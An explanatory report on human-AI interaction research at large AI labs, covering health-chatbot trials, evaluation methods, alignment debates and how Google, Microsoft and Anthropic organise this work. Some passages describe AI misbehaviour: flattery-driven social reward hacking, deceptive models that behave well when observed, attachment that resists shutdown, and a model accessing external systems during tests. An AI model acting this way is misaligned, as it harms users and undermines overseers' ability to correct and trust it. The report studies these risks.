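# Human-AI interaction research at large AI laboratories: what it studies, how it is organised and how it bears on safety and society

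## What human-AI interaction research studies

Human-AI interaction research studies what people expect of an AI system, how they phrase their requests, how far they rely on the answers, how they supervise work they have handed over, and how using AI changes their judgement and skills. It is part of human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. *What is (H)CI* (Agarwal, Forghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a long shift in HCI from treating people as processors of information on a screen to asking about their concerns and values. Human-AI interaction developed within HCI as AI systems began to act less like tools and more like collaborators. Unlike a spreadsheet or a word processor, these systems learn their behaviour from data, can be wrong, and change. Universities do much of the research, and so do Google, Microsoft, Anthropic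 and OpenAI, which study their own products.

### A question about a medicine

Suppose a woman who takes a daily tablet for high blood pressure has felt dizzy for a week and asks a chatbot whether she can halve the dose. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes its reply by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text.

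KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in its poll *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) that 32% of American adults had asked chatbots about their health in the past year. Most wanted quick advice, but trouble affording or reaching care was also a reason, particularly for younger adults. Yam (2026) reported for the Pew Research Center, in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, that nearly all such users find the information helpful. However, people can find an answer helpful even when it is wrong. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes a lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, by the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy who died after tapering off her medication. The family alleges that the chatbot gave dangerous and inaccurate advice, but the allegation does not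 establish what caused her death.

If a woman asks a chatbot about her dizziness, a researcher would first study what she thinks the chatbot is. She may suppose that it can see her prescriptions or that it looks up each answer in a medical reference. The researcher would also study how she words her question, including whether she mentions the water tablet she also takes, and whether she asks why she is dizzy or asks something that invites a yes. Another topic is how much she trusts the reply, and whether that trust rests on past accuracy or on an assured tone. Accepting a wrong output is called overreliance, and rejecting a right one is called underreliance; either could hurt her here. The researcher would then look at whether she checks the answer, whether she could do so with a package leaflet and no medical training, and whether she halves the tablet, rings the pharmacist or does nothing.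 A longer study would examine whether she still rings the pharmacist at all six months later.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested several of these points on 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that would fit each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

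This is a randomised controlled trial because people are assigned to groups by chance. With enough people, chance spreads age, schooling, medical knowledge and everything else roughly evenly across the groups. If the results then differ by more than luck would explain, the cause is whatever the researchers varied.

Given the full scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times theirs. The groups did not differ detectably in choosing a course of action.

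Some of the models' knowledge did not reach the participants' final answers. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of what the model needed. Even when a relevant condition came up, roughly half of the conversations ended with an answer that omitted it. These omissions are understandable, because the models raised an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and participants had little to help them tell which were right. One remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another sensibly held back a detail and used it later to test what the model had suggested.

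The participants were imagining an illness, and the three models are well behind those of late 2026, so the percentages describe older products. The trial also ended at the answer, so it could not measure later habits. To study habits, researchers often use observational studies, which record what people do without assigning them to conditions. KFF's poll is an example, as is an analysis of logged conversations. Such studies can cover far more people over far longer, but they show association, not cause. If regular users of health chatbots turned out to be in worse health a year later, bad advice might explain it. But KFF found that some people use chatbots because they have trouble getting care, and that trouble could produce the same pattern without any bad advice.

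### From symbiosis to mixed initiative

The idea that people and computers could think through problems together is older than the personal computer. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) observed that computers could solve only problems that someone had fully formulated in advance. He wanted them to help formulate problems too, and to work fast enough to inform decisions as they were being made. Part of his evidence was a record of his own working hours in 1957, which showed that about 85% of his "thinking" time had gone on preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he had the graphs, the relations in them were obvious. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but it suggested a division of labour in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with the rare cases that no program covered, while machines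 did the routine work in between.

Much current research concerns people like the woman with the blood pressure tablets, who is asking because she cannot judge the answer herself. Licklider's user, by contrast, was an expert who could judge the output on sight.

By the 1990s HCI researchers disagreed about how much a computer should do without being asked. Some built interface "agents" that monitored the user's activity and acted on their own. Others worked on direct manipulation, in which visible objects on the screen move only when the user moves them. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out twelve principles for combining the two approaches, so that either the person or the software can take the next step. Under these principles, software that is unsure what the user wants should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting, and ask if the answer is worth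 the interruption. When in doubt it should do less, but do it correctly, and the user should always have an easy way to start the service, stop it or repair its work.

Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft Research, tried the principles out in LookOut, an add-on to the Outlook mail program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability *p* that she wanted to schedule something. It then did one of three things: wait, ask her, or go ahead and fill in an appointment. The choice between acting and not acting rests on a comparison of expected values, where *u* is the value of an outcome to the user on a scale from zero to one:

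- acting: *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)
- not acting: *p* × *u*(wait, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(wait, unwanted)

The software should act only when the probability that the user wants help is above a threshold, *p*\*, at which the expected gain from acting equals the expected loss. If *b* is what the user gains from help she wanted, and *c* is what she loses from help she did not want, then *p*\* = *c* / (*b* + *c*). With made-up values of 0.2 for *b* and 0.6 for *c*, the software should be more than 75% sure that she wants help before it acts. Opening a calendar window that she can close with one click has a small *c*, so the software can do it even when fairly unsure. Unrequested advice to halve the dose of a heart drug has a very large *c*, so the software should be much surer before giving it.

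The word "agent" now refers to an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, with limited human direction. An agent might answer a patient's question about her prescription, as a chatbot would, and then reorder it.

### Software that learns

LookOut already used a learned classifier to estimate *p*. Horvitz had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, but people had written the rest of the program by hand. Later systems relied far more on learning. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Require Progress Across all of Computer Science* (Hager, Bryant and colleagues, 2017), a white paper that Horvitz co-wrote, explains that programmers of such systems build a framework, and training on large amounts of data produces the actual "program", such as the numerical weights of a neural network. Programmers therefore don't write specific code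 for a case such as dizziness and blood pressure tablets.

A chatbot's language model is trained in stages. Developers first train it on a large body of text, after which it can continue a passage plausibly but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Post-training then shapes how it behaves towards users. This stage often uses human feedback, in which people read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. People cannot read every answer the model writes during training, so developers use the recorded choices to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which of two answers people would rate higher. The preference model scores the language model's answers, and the training procedure adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

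In this way, the raters' preferences carry over to conversations they never saw. If raters tend to prefer a reassuring reply about a dose to one that refers the user to a pharmacist, training on their choices will push the model towards reassuring replies, regardless of which reply is medically right.

When a system's behaviour is learned, designers also can't rely on some things they normally can. In *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design*, Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues (2020) traced the difficulty to uncertainty about what a system can do and the complexity of its output. They found that the difficulty varies across four levels of system, each with its own subset of these problems.

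A chatbot accepts any text in a single box, whereas a dosage calculator has separate boxes for age, weight and drug. The calculator's designer can list and test the permitted entries, and the same entry will give the same figure each time. In *Prompting Considered Harmful* (2024), an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, Meredith Ringel Morris, who directs human-AI interaction research at Google DeepMind, argued that unlimited input can itself be a barrier because it does not help a novice see what the system can do. Menus or templates, she suggested, may suit some people better. She also objected that small changes of spelling, punctuation or phrasing, which a human listener would ignore, can alter the output substantially, and that the same input may not give the same output twice.

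Bean and colleagues found that two participants had described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The product can also change after people have learned to use it. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022) lists adaptation over time among the features that distinguish these systems from conventional software, along with outputs that are hard to reconcile with users' expectations. The woman may have learned that her chatbot always asks about other medicines. After an update it may stop asking, and she has no particular reason to notice. Researchers have a similar problem, because a model can be out of date by the time a careful trial of it is run and published.

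Some of this will become outdated. Morris was writing about the models of 2024, and newer ones may well be less sensitive to a misplaced comma. But if a user hasn't mentioned a second tablet and it appears in no record the model can reach, any model, however good, would have to ask to find out about it.

### Morris's programme for the field

Morris has also drawn up an agenda for HCI as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds typical human abilities across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues treat AGI as a matter of degree and grade systems by how well they perform, over how wide a range of tasks, and with how much autonomy.

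Morris (2025), in *HCI for AGI*, named seven areas for HCI researchers to work on. Interaction techniques are the ways a person communicates with a system, such as speech, gesture or, more speculatively, signals read from the brain. Interface design covers what the person sees, and physical form covers what they hold or wear. Design methods need work because it is hard to mock up a product when nobody has seen what it can do. The other three areas are evaluation methods, benchmarks and data collection. Morris (2026), in a lecture also called *HCI for AGI*, presented the same areas as ways to speed up both progress towards advanced AI and its adoption. Adoption is a commercial aim as well as a scientific one, and a finding that people should use a product less would be hard to reconcile with it.

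Solid evidence supports the call for better evaluation. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items for scoring models, and medical benchmarks typically consist of exam questions. Bean and colleagues chose exam questions that matched their ten scenarios and found that the models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using those models. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the human results. A developer relying on either test would have missed the difficulty people had when using the models.

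Other questions on the agenda are still open. In *AGI is Coming... Is HCI Ready?*, Morris asks how to build an interface for a system that may deceive its user, intentionally or not. She also asks how people can bridge the "gulf of evaluation", the gap between what a system presents and what a person can understand of it, when the system has reached its answer in a way that is unlike human thinking or too complex to follow.

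Morris complains that machine-learning researchers do not typically regard HCI as core to their field in the way that model building is, and she insists that it must not become a "second class citizen" to AI. She also counts good interaction design as part of AI safety, which not everyone accepts. She leads a group that does this research, so she has a professional stake in the argument. An obvious objection is that if models keep improving, they will eventually understand whatever people type, and the interface will no longer need separate attention.

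Morris anticipated this objection, writing that progress towards AGI is gradual and that work on the user's experience improves the systems people have in the meantime. The objection also assumes that model building could solve the problem without research on users. A better model might ask the woman what else she takes before it says anything about her dose, but somebody first has to discover that patients leave out the second tablet, and then find out whether asking prompts them to mention it. In Bean and colleagues' sample, nine of the sixteen people who began with partial information never mentioned any further symptoms.

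## How the work relates to AI safety and societal impact

Whether interaction research belongs to AI safety depends partly on which harms a person has in mind. A chatbot can harm its user, for example by wrongly telling the woman with dizzy spells to halve her tablets. It can also harm someone else by giving a user what he wants, as when a man asks how to poison a relative with the same tablets and it tells him. Other effects appear only in aggregate. If a chatbot is slightly too quick to send dizzy people to hospital, each of them loses an evening and no single conversation looks alarming, but the emergency department fills up and a patient with a stroke waits longer.

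User studies are an obvious way to find harm to users. It is less clear what they can do about users who intend to harm others, such as a poisoner, or how they would detect effects that build up across many users, such as a crowded waiting room.

### One hazard at three layers

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing AI systems at three layers. Capability tests examine the model and its technical parts, such as the training data and output filters. Interaction tests examine what happens to the people who use the system, including whether it works better for some groups than for others. Systemic tests examine the system's effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

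Weidinger and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, took the idea from safety engineering. Engineers used to assess a hazardous process by working out how each component could fail and adding up the results. That approach fails when software and people interact freely, because harm can then come from the combination. Researchers can work on all the layers at once. The group used misinformation as its example, and researchers have since studied one form of it, false health advice, at some length.

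A capability test checks whether the model gives false or unsafe advice. In HealthBench, OpenAI's health test, the model is given a stored conversation and asked for the best possible reply to the user's last message. Another model then grades the reply against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025).

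Scores on tests of this kind have risen quickly. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians rated replies from the model GPT-5.5 Instant above replies that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. It also reports that the share of real health replies that the company's monitors flagged for a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. These are large gains in the quality of replies, but they don't show what people did after reading them.

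Capability tests can also mismeasure the model itself. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, on triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The product rated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that this figure came from four written cases, each in sixteen variants. The test also made the model pick one of four letters and did not allow it to ask questions.

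They also tested five other models on an asthma emergency scenario they had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department in 25 attempts when it had to pick a lettered option, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. The same change raised GPT-5.2 from 4 correct answers to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

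Switching to free text did not clearly make the test fairer. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues reran the original 60 cases on six models, rewriting them as ordinary patient messages with free-text answers lowered the overall score slightly, from 81.8% to 78.7%. On the four emergency cases, the share of answers scored as not urgent enough rose from 17% to 50%. All of those answers had told the patient to get care the same day, which was scored as care within 24 to 48 hours. Also, 60% of the free-text answers made the next step depend on something the patient had to check or report, and a test that stops after one reply cannot show whether the patient does so. The researchers had no access to ChatGPT Health, so their work casts doubt on the 51.6% but does not provide a better figure.

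*CARE-Bench* (2026), another test of triage, includes almost exactly the complaint of the woman with the tablets. The user says only that she feels dizzy, and the right answer depends on what she has not yet said. If she then reports weakness on one side of her body, she needs emergency care at once, but if she skipped a meal and soon recovered, brief self-care advice may be enough. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's first message and a well-described case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history, a step left out of tests that start from a complete written case. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the history matched the final one in 66 cases.

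The trial by Bean and colleagues tested interaction and found that members of the public did much worse with the models than the models did alone. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a more encouraging interaction test, offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health App. The researchers compared a chatbot given minimal instructions with two versions of an agent designed to help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Independent clinicians found the agents' conversations more comprehensive, better suited to each patient's circumstances and similarly safe. People who used the agents also felt prepared more often. However, they answered the survey straight after the conversation, so the study cannot show whether their appointments went any better. Mistakes also matter less in preparing for an appointment than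 in deciding whether to make one.

*CARE-Bench* cites KFF's finding that 41% of people who get health information from AI said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider. OpenAI says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions each week. If, hypothetically, one in 10,000 of them made an unnecessary hospital visit as a result, hospitals would see more than 23,000 extra visits a week. A trial with about a thousand participants would probably include none of these people, and it would be just as likely to miss visits that a chatbot rightly prevented.

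To find such effects, researchers would need hospital records and some way of comparing places or periods with more and less chatbot use. Even then, they might see that emergency departments had become busier without learning which replies caused the increase. Weidinger and colleagues thought governments and other outside bodies were often best placed to do this work, although the companies that run the products hold useful data. They surveyed existing tests in October 2023 and found that most examined capability, while tests at the other two layers were rare.

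Systemic evidence on health advice is still limited. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026), a review, describes a test in which experts and non-experts both judged only 31% of 94 ChatGPT answers to incomplete self-diagnosis questions to be correct. According to the review, the researchers did not measure how often anyone was misdiagnosed or treated late.

### People as part of the safety method

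In the three-layer scheme, people appear mainly as those whom a system might harm. An older paper, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), also gives them a role in alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably do what people want. Human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so developers train models on people's judgements of which actions or answers are better, as they do with preference models.

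Training AI on human judgments involves uncertainty about people as well as about machine learning, because people have biases, lack specialist knowledge and can follow only so much complexity. Different ways of asking people for judgments will therefore produce better or worse data, and finding out which is which takes experiments on people. Irving and Askell, who were then at OpenAI, expected the problem to grow as AI improved, because a more capable system can give answers that sound plausible and are wrong in ways that are hard to spot. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since a system trained on human approval may have no standard of truth apart from what people approve of.

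They illustrated this with a method called debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge reads the transcript and picks the winner. Training rewards the winner, so each system learns to argue as convincingly as it can. In their example about where to go on holiday, one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge would not have thought of the passport, but can follow the argument once a system raises it. The researchers hope that honest arguments will win because a good opponent can expose dishonest ones.

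Whether debate improves judgement depends on the judge. A judge who is willing to drop a bias after a debater points it out may reach better conclusions than she could alone. But if she enjoys hearing her bias confirmed, she may reward whichever system flatters it, and training will then produce more flattery. Irving and Askell suspected that debate improves judgement above some threshold of ability and worsens it below that threshold, though they said this was only an intuition.

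Irving and Askell proposed having people play the debaters to test the method before capable enough systems existed. HCI researchers have long used a version of this technique, called "Wizard of Oz", in which a hidden person does the work of a machine that nobody has built yet. But in Irving and Askell's experiments, participants would know they were dealing with people. The paper calls for experiments and reports no results, but it clearly connects the study of human judgement with the control of systems more capable than their judges.

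Alignment can also continue after training, while someone is using the product. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) observed in *Interactive AI Alignment* that people used to tell a computer which operation to perform and now describe the outcome they want. The user and the system therefore need to agree on what the system should do (specification alignment) and how it should do it (process alignment), and the user needs to be able to check and understand the result (evaluation alignment).

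Suppose the woman tells an agent to sort out her tablets. She may want it to reorder them or to ask her doctor about a lower dose, and specification involves settling which. Process includes whether the agent may read her medical record and whether she can stop it halfway. She also has to be able to tell whether the right drug at the right strength is on its way. Even experts can fail at this kind of checking. Terry and colleagues recall that twelve referees spent four years on a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, a problem in geometry, and could not certify that it was correct.

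*SPEAR* (2026) extends this approach to agents and defines alignment as a continuing process in which people and AI systems build and repair a shared understanding, an appropriate division of control, and a level of reliance that the system deserves. By that definition, much human-AI interaction research is alignment research. Terry and colleagues were more cautious, adopting the word "alignment" but explicitly limiting their coverage of AI safety and deceptive AI.

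Both accounts start from what a person wants and address how a system can serve her. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that the system may change what she wants. Alignment researchers have usually assumed, for convenience, that a person's preferences are stable and exist independently of the system. Neither assumption is safe in a long relationship with a chatbot, because her goals may shift, as may the way she rates the system's behaviour. Training then depends on preferences that the system itself helps to change. Socioaffective alignment means making a system serve human goals while taking account of this mutual influence.

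Its characteristic failure is what Kirk and colleagues call social reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more to clean up. In the social version, a system uses flattery or emotional cues to get longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's wellbeing. To specify what the system should do instead, designers would have to resolve conflicts within the same user: between what they want now and what will be good for them later, between receiving useful advice and making their own choices, and between a chatbot's company and other people's.

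Kirk and colleagues also link users' attachment to chatbots to corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to modify a system or shut it down without resistance. A companion chatbot might undermine this, even if it has no plan to survive, when its users are so attached that they fight its withdrawal. Kirk and colleagues cite users who described heartbreak after a change of content policy and grief when a service closed. These cases show that the mechanism is possible, but not how common it is, and the paper notes that most research on how people respond to computers comes from single sessions.

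### The case for keeping safety narrow

User studies may not detect the risk that worries many safety researchers most, which is a model that pursues aims of its own. These studies record how a model behaves with users, and a model that was concealing something would have good reason to behave well with them. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should learn how a model works by talking to it. It accepts, however, that this may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and that methods which inspect the model's internal workings may be better where the stakes are high.

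Some failures involve no ordinary user, so studies of ChatGPT's customers would not find them. For example, OpenAI tightened its research controls in August 2026 after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Catastrophic misuse poses a different problem for interaction research. A chatbot that understands a request for help making a biological weapon, follows the user's preferred method and helps him check the result meets all three of Terry and colleagues' forms of alignment, and improving the interaction increases the danger. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that does what people want will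 also help dangerous people. They think some approaches could avoid this tradeoff, and they look to robustness, methods for controlling AI systems and, above all, good governance.

Interaction researchers learn from how people use a product, but nobody could correct a product after it had caused human extinction. In *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects to relying on that sort of learning when extinction is a possible failure. It holds that if there is a decent chance of extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid it.

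Finally, researchers and money are limited. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) observes that alignment work has commercial as well as safety value, and recommends that governments and others acting in the public interest specifically support the part that reduces accidents or misuse. This reasoning applies even more strongly to interaction research, because companies already have good commercial reasons to make their chatbots easy to use and pleasant to talk to. If a company can count that as safety work, its safety budget can grow without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

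### What the two sides disagree about

Much of this is right, and user studies cannot replace inspecting models or restricting dangerous capabilities. But the criticism does not rebut Irving and Askell's argument, which concerns the same advanced systems that worry the critics. When developers inspect a model's internals or monitor its actions, somebody still has to read the result, decide whether it is suspicious and act on it, and finding out how well they do this means studying people. User studies range from experiments on whether judges can catch a debater who is deliberately misleading them, which are also studies of deception, to comparisons of two menu designs, which hardly anyone would call safety research. Since the field's name covers both, it makes more sense to judge a particular study's relevance to safety by what it could help prevent.

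Interaction research also bears on misuse. Weidinger and colleagues suggest recording how difficult testers find it to use a system for malicious ends. A novice with a harmful purpose may have as much trouble drawing on a model's knowledge as Bean and colleagues' participants did. If so, testing that knowledge alone would overstate the danger, and a better interface might increase the danger. This is an inference from medical scenarios, but researchers could test it.

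*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) makes the broader reply that a model can give correct answers and still fail its users if they cannot verify those answers or steer how the model reaches them. Evidence on health advice supports this. The argument is a weaker reply to someone worried about extinction, who can accept it fully and still think the problem minor.

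That person disagrees with interaction researchers about priority. The disagreement depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it might come, which studies of users will not settle. Weidinger and colleagues hoped that one framework could serve both the people who study present harms and those who study extreme risks, because these harms and risks now arise from the same systems. A shared framework would help them compare results, but funders could not use it to decide how to divide a budget.

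Other parts of the disagreement are about the definition of "safety". Someone who uses it to mean preventing catastrophe and someone who uses it to mean preventing harm may agree on every fact about the dizzy woman and still disagree about whether her case belongs. The word still matters because companies tie funding, staffing and release decisions to it.

The dispute about evidence is the one that research could resolve. It is not yet clear whether people's performance in overseeing today's models predicts how well they would oversee much more capable ones, or whether users' attachment to a chatbot would in practice stop a company from withdrawing it. Findings on either question could strengthen or weaken a reasonable sceptic's doubts.

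### Where the companies draw the line

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. Under this scheme, unintentionally wrong advice about a tablet is a mistake, and a crowded emergency department is a structural risk. The paper sets mistakes aside because they involve no adversary, so standard engineering practices such as testing can drastically reduce them. It is concerned with severe harm, which does not include a single wrong dose. Still, Bean and colleagues' trial shows that testing a medical chatbot would have to include people.

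According to the paper, structural risks often each need their own approach. *Risk Areas*, an online summary of the paper, lists examples such as AI companions that distort genuine relationships and a gradual loss of human control over political and economic decisions. Most of what Kirk and colleagues describe would therefore fall outside the main strategy, although one of those colleagues, Gabriel, works at Google DeepMind. Human judgement does have a role in the strategy against misalignment, which begins with good oversight.

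Anthropic describes its Societal Impacts group as studying how AI affects people "both individually and collectively", which covers harm to users and aggregate effects. It lists this group separately from Alignment, which works on the risks of AI models and on keeping future ones helpful, honest and harmless, and from the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests what AI systems can do.

OpenAI has used the word "safety" in a broad and a narrow sense. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) names three kinds of failure: human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. Its examples of misalignment include an AI that influences people to do things they otherwise would not, which could cover a chatbot that flatters a user into a bad decision. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is narrower and covers frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm, such as biological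 and chemical ones. OpenAI decided at the same time to handle persuasion outside that framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the framework's revision as a whole. Some praised its clearer risk categories, and others voiced concern.

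Both senses appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* (2026), which counts mental health among its "safety evaluations" and adds tests for users under 18. OpenAI ran the safety evaluations at the model's lowest reasoning settings, because most people use it that way, and ran its assessments of dangerous capabilities at the highest, to find the limits of what the model could do. This makes sense because harm to users depends on typical use, while one determined attacker may be enough to cause a catastrophe. In May 2026 OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to "the most serious risks". According to eWeek, OpenAI was preparing another version by August, so the boundary between the two senses may change again.

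## How the companies organise the work

Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have put their human-AI interaction researchers in quite different parts of the company, and how easily a researcher can gather evidence, get the product changed and publish depends on where she works. Suppose she suspects that people who ask about blood pressure tablets usually leave out the other drugs they take. To find out, she needs conversations to study or patients to watch. If she is right, the post-training team could teach the model to ask, or the app's designers could add a prompt, but she probably can't order either group to do it. She may also want to tell doctors and rival companies, which requires permission to publish.

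The companies often move their research teams around. Much of the public record consists of launch announcements, staff profiles and job advertisements, so a description of a team may be accurate only for the date it was written.

### Google and Google DeepMind

In July 2017, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas of the Google Brain team launched People + AI Research (PAIR) to organise this research at Google. They aimed to serve engineers, professionals such as doctors and farmers, and everyday users (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2017, *PAIR*). Their first two tools showed engineers their training data, because a fault in a machine learning system may lie in the data rather than the code.

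By May 2023 PAIR was part of the Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology team in Google Research, and Lucas Dixon and Michael Terry co-led PAIR. It published research, software and teaching material, including a guidebook for designers. In *Responsible AI at Google Research*, Dixon and Terry (2023) also describe how one project led to a product. PAIR studied how people could prototype software by giving a language model instructions in ordinary language. This work produced PromptMaker, which won an honourable mention at a leading HCI conference in 2022. Google built on it to make MakerSuite, which Dixon and Terry say cut the time needed for a prototype from months to minutes. PAIR also built another tool, PromptInfuser, using what it learned from an exploratory study with five designers.

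The MakerSuite research reached a product within about a year, perhaps because it helped developers do something they already wanted to do. A finding that a chatbot should slow its users down by asking more questions might meet more resistance.

Morris, whose agenda for the field was discussed earlier, once directed PAIR. Google Research's undated profile *Meredith Ringel Morris*, online in November 2026, lists her current post as Director and Principal Scientist for Human-AI Interaction at Google DeepMind. She managed research at Microsoft before joining Google. Her remit is "foundational research", which suggests her work is less tied to any one product than PAIR's was when it was building tools.

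One project on her profile, SpeakFaster, used a language model to expand heavily abbreviated phrases entered by people who type with their eyes. Two users with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, entered text 29% to 60% faster than they otherwise did. The sample was very small, but the researchers could see how each person worked with the system, which they could not have learned from a log of finished messages.

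Other researchers at Google DeepMind approach the subject through ethics. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher there, co-wrote the paper on socioaffective alignment, and Weidinger and colleagues proposed testing AI systems at three layers. Both set out what companies ought to measure, but not specific changes for product teams to make.

### Microsoft's researchers and advisers

Microsoft has an advisory body called Aether, short for AI Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research. Microsoft's *The HAX Toolkit story*, online in 2025, describes a team of human-AI interaction researchers and practitioners with ties to Aether and Microsoft Research. The team makes tools for people who build AI products and tests those tools with product teams.

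Microsoft's best-known work on human-AI interaction is a set of design guidelines from 2019. Product teams that tried to follow the guidelines found that these affected which data to collect and how to train the model, and that such choices were hard to undo by the time a designer was working on the screen. Planning took less effort when engineers, designers and managers did it together at the start, so the researchers worked with more than 40 AI practitioners to develop a workbook for those early conversations.

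The researchers also found that teams often noticed problems in the interaction late, when they typically cost more to fix. In response they made the HAX Playbook, with input from 12 designers and other specialists in user experience. It takes a team through common ways an AI system can fail. Before building a pharmacy chatbot, for example, a team could work out what should happen when it mistakes one drug's name for another.

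Aether's role is to advise, so a product team could fill in the workbook carefully and still release the chatbot unchanged. Microsoft's account describes how practitioners helped to make and test the tools, but not how many products changed as a result. The researchers learned things, however, that a study of customers would have missed. They might have learned from a log of conversations that a chatbot never asks about a second drug, but not that the designers thought of the question too late to collect the data they needed for it.

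### Anthropic's Societal Impacts team

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team began with one person, Deep Ganguli. In May 2020 he was research director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, and OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an early large language model, worried him enough that he wanted to help guide the technology. His friend Jack Clark, formerly OpenAI's policy director, recruited him to Anthropic, according to *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a profile in The Verge (Field, 2025). Esin Durmus, the team's second member, joined in February 2023, a month before the company launched its chatbot, Claude. By December 2025 the team had nine members, in a company of more than 2,000. Ganguli still led the team in April 2026.

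At first the team tested models before release and tried to anticipate how people would use them. Once Claude had thousands of users, and later millions, the team had no way to see what they were doing. The team responded with Clio, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. The tool groups conversations by topic so that researchers can see patterns without reading the conversations.

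Miles McCain, who built Clio, and Alex Tamkin used it to check Anthropic's safety monitoring. They worked with the company's Safeguards team, which works against misuse, and found a network of bots using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Anthropic's automatic classifiers had missed the network. The researchers published the finding, and the company stepped up its detection of coordinated misuse. Because the Safeguards team had helped produce the finding, it was clear who should receive it.

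The team's work on elections followed a similar pattern. Societal Impacts built tests of how people might misuse Claude in an election and ran them periodically, and the safety team used the results to set its priorities.

Findings about ordinary users had a less certain route into Anthropic's models and products. Most of the team told Field that they wanted the company to use their research more to improve both directly. Ganguli met the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, once a month, and they often discussed how to do this. He did not speak regularly with the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Executives rarely assigned the team's projects. Amodei once messaged Ganguli to propose a study of AI's economic effects, unaware that the team was already discussing one.

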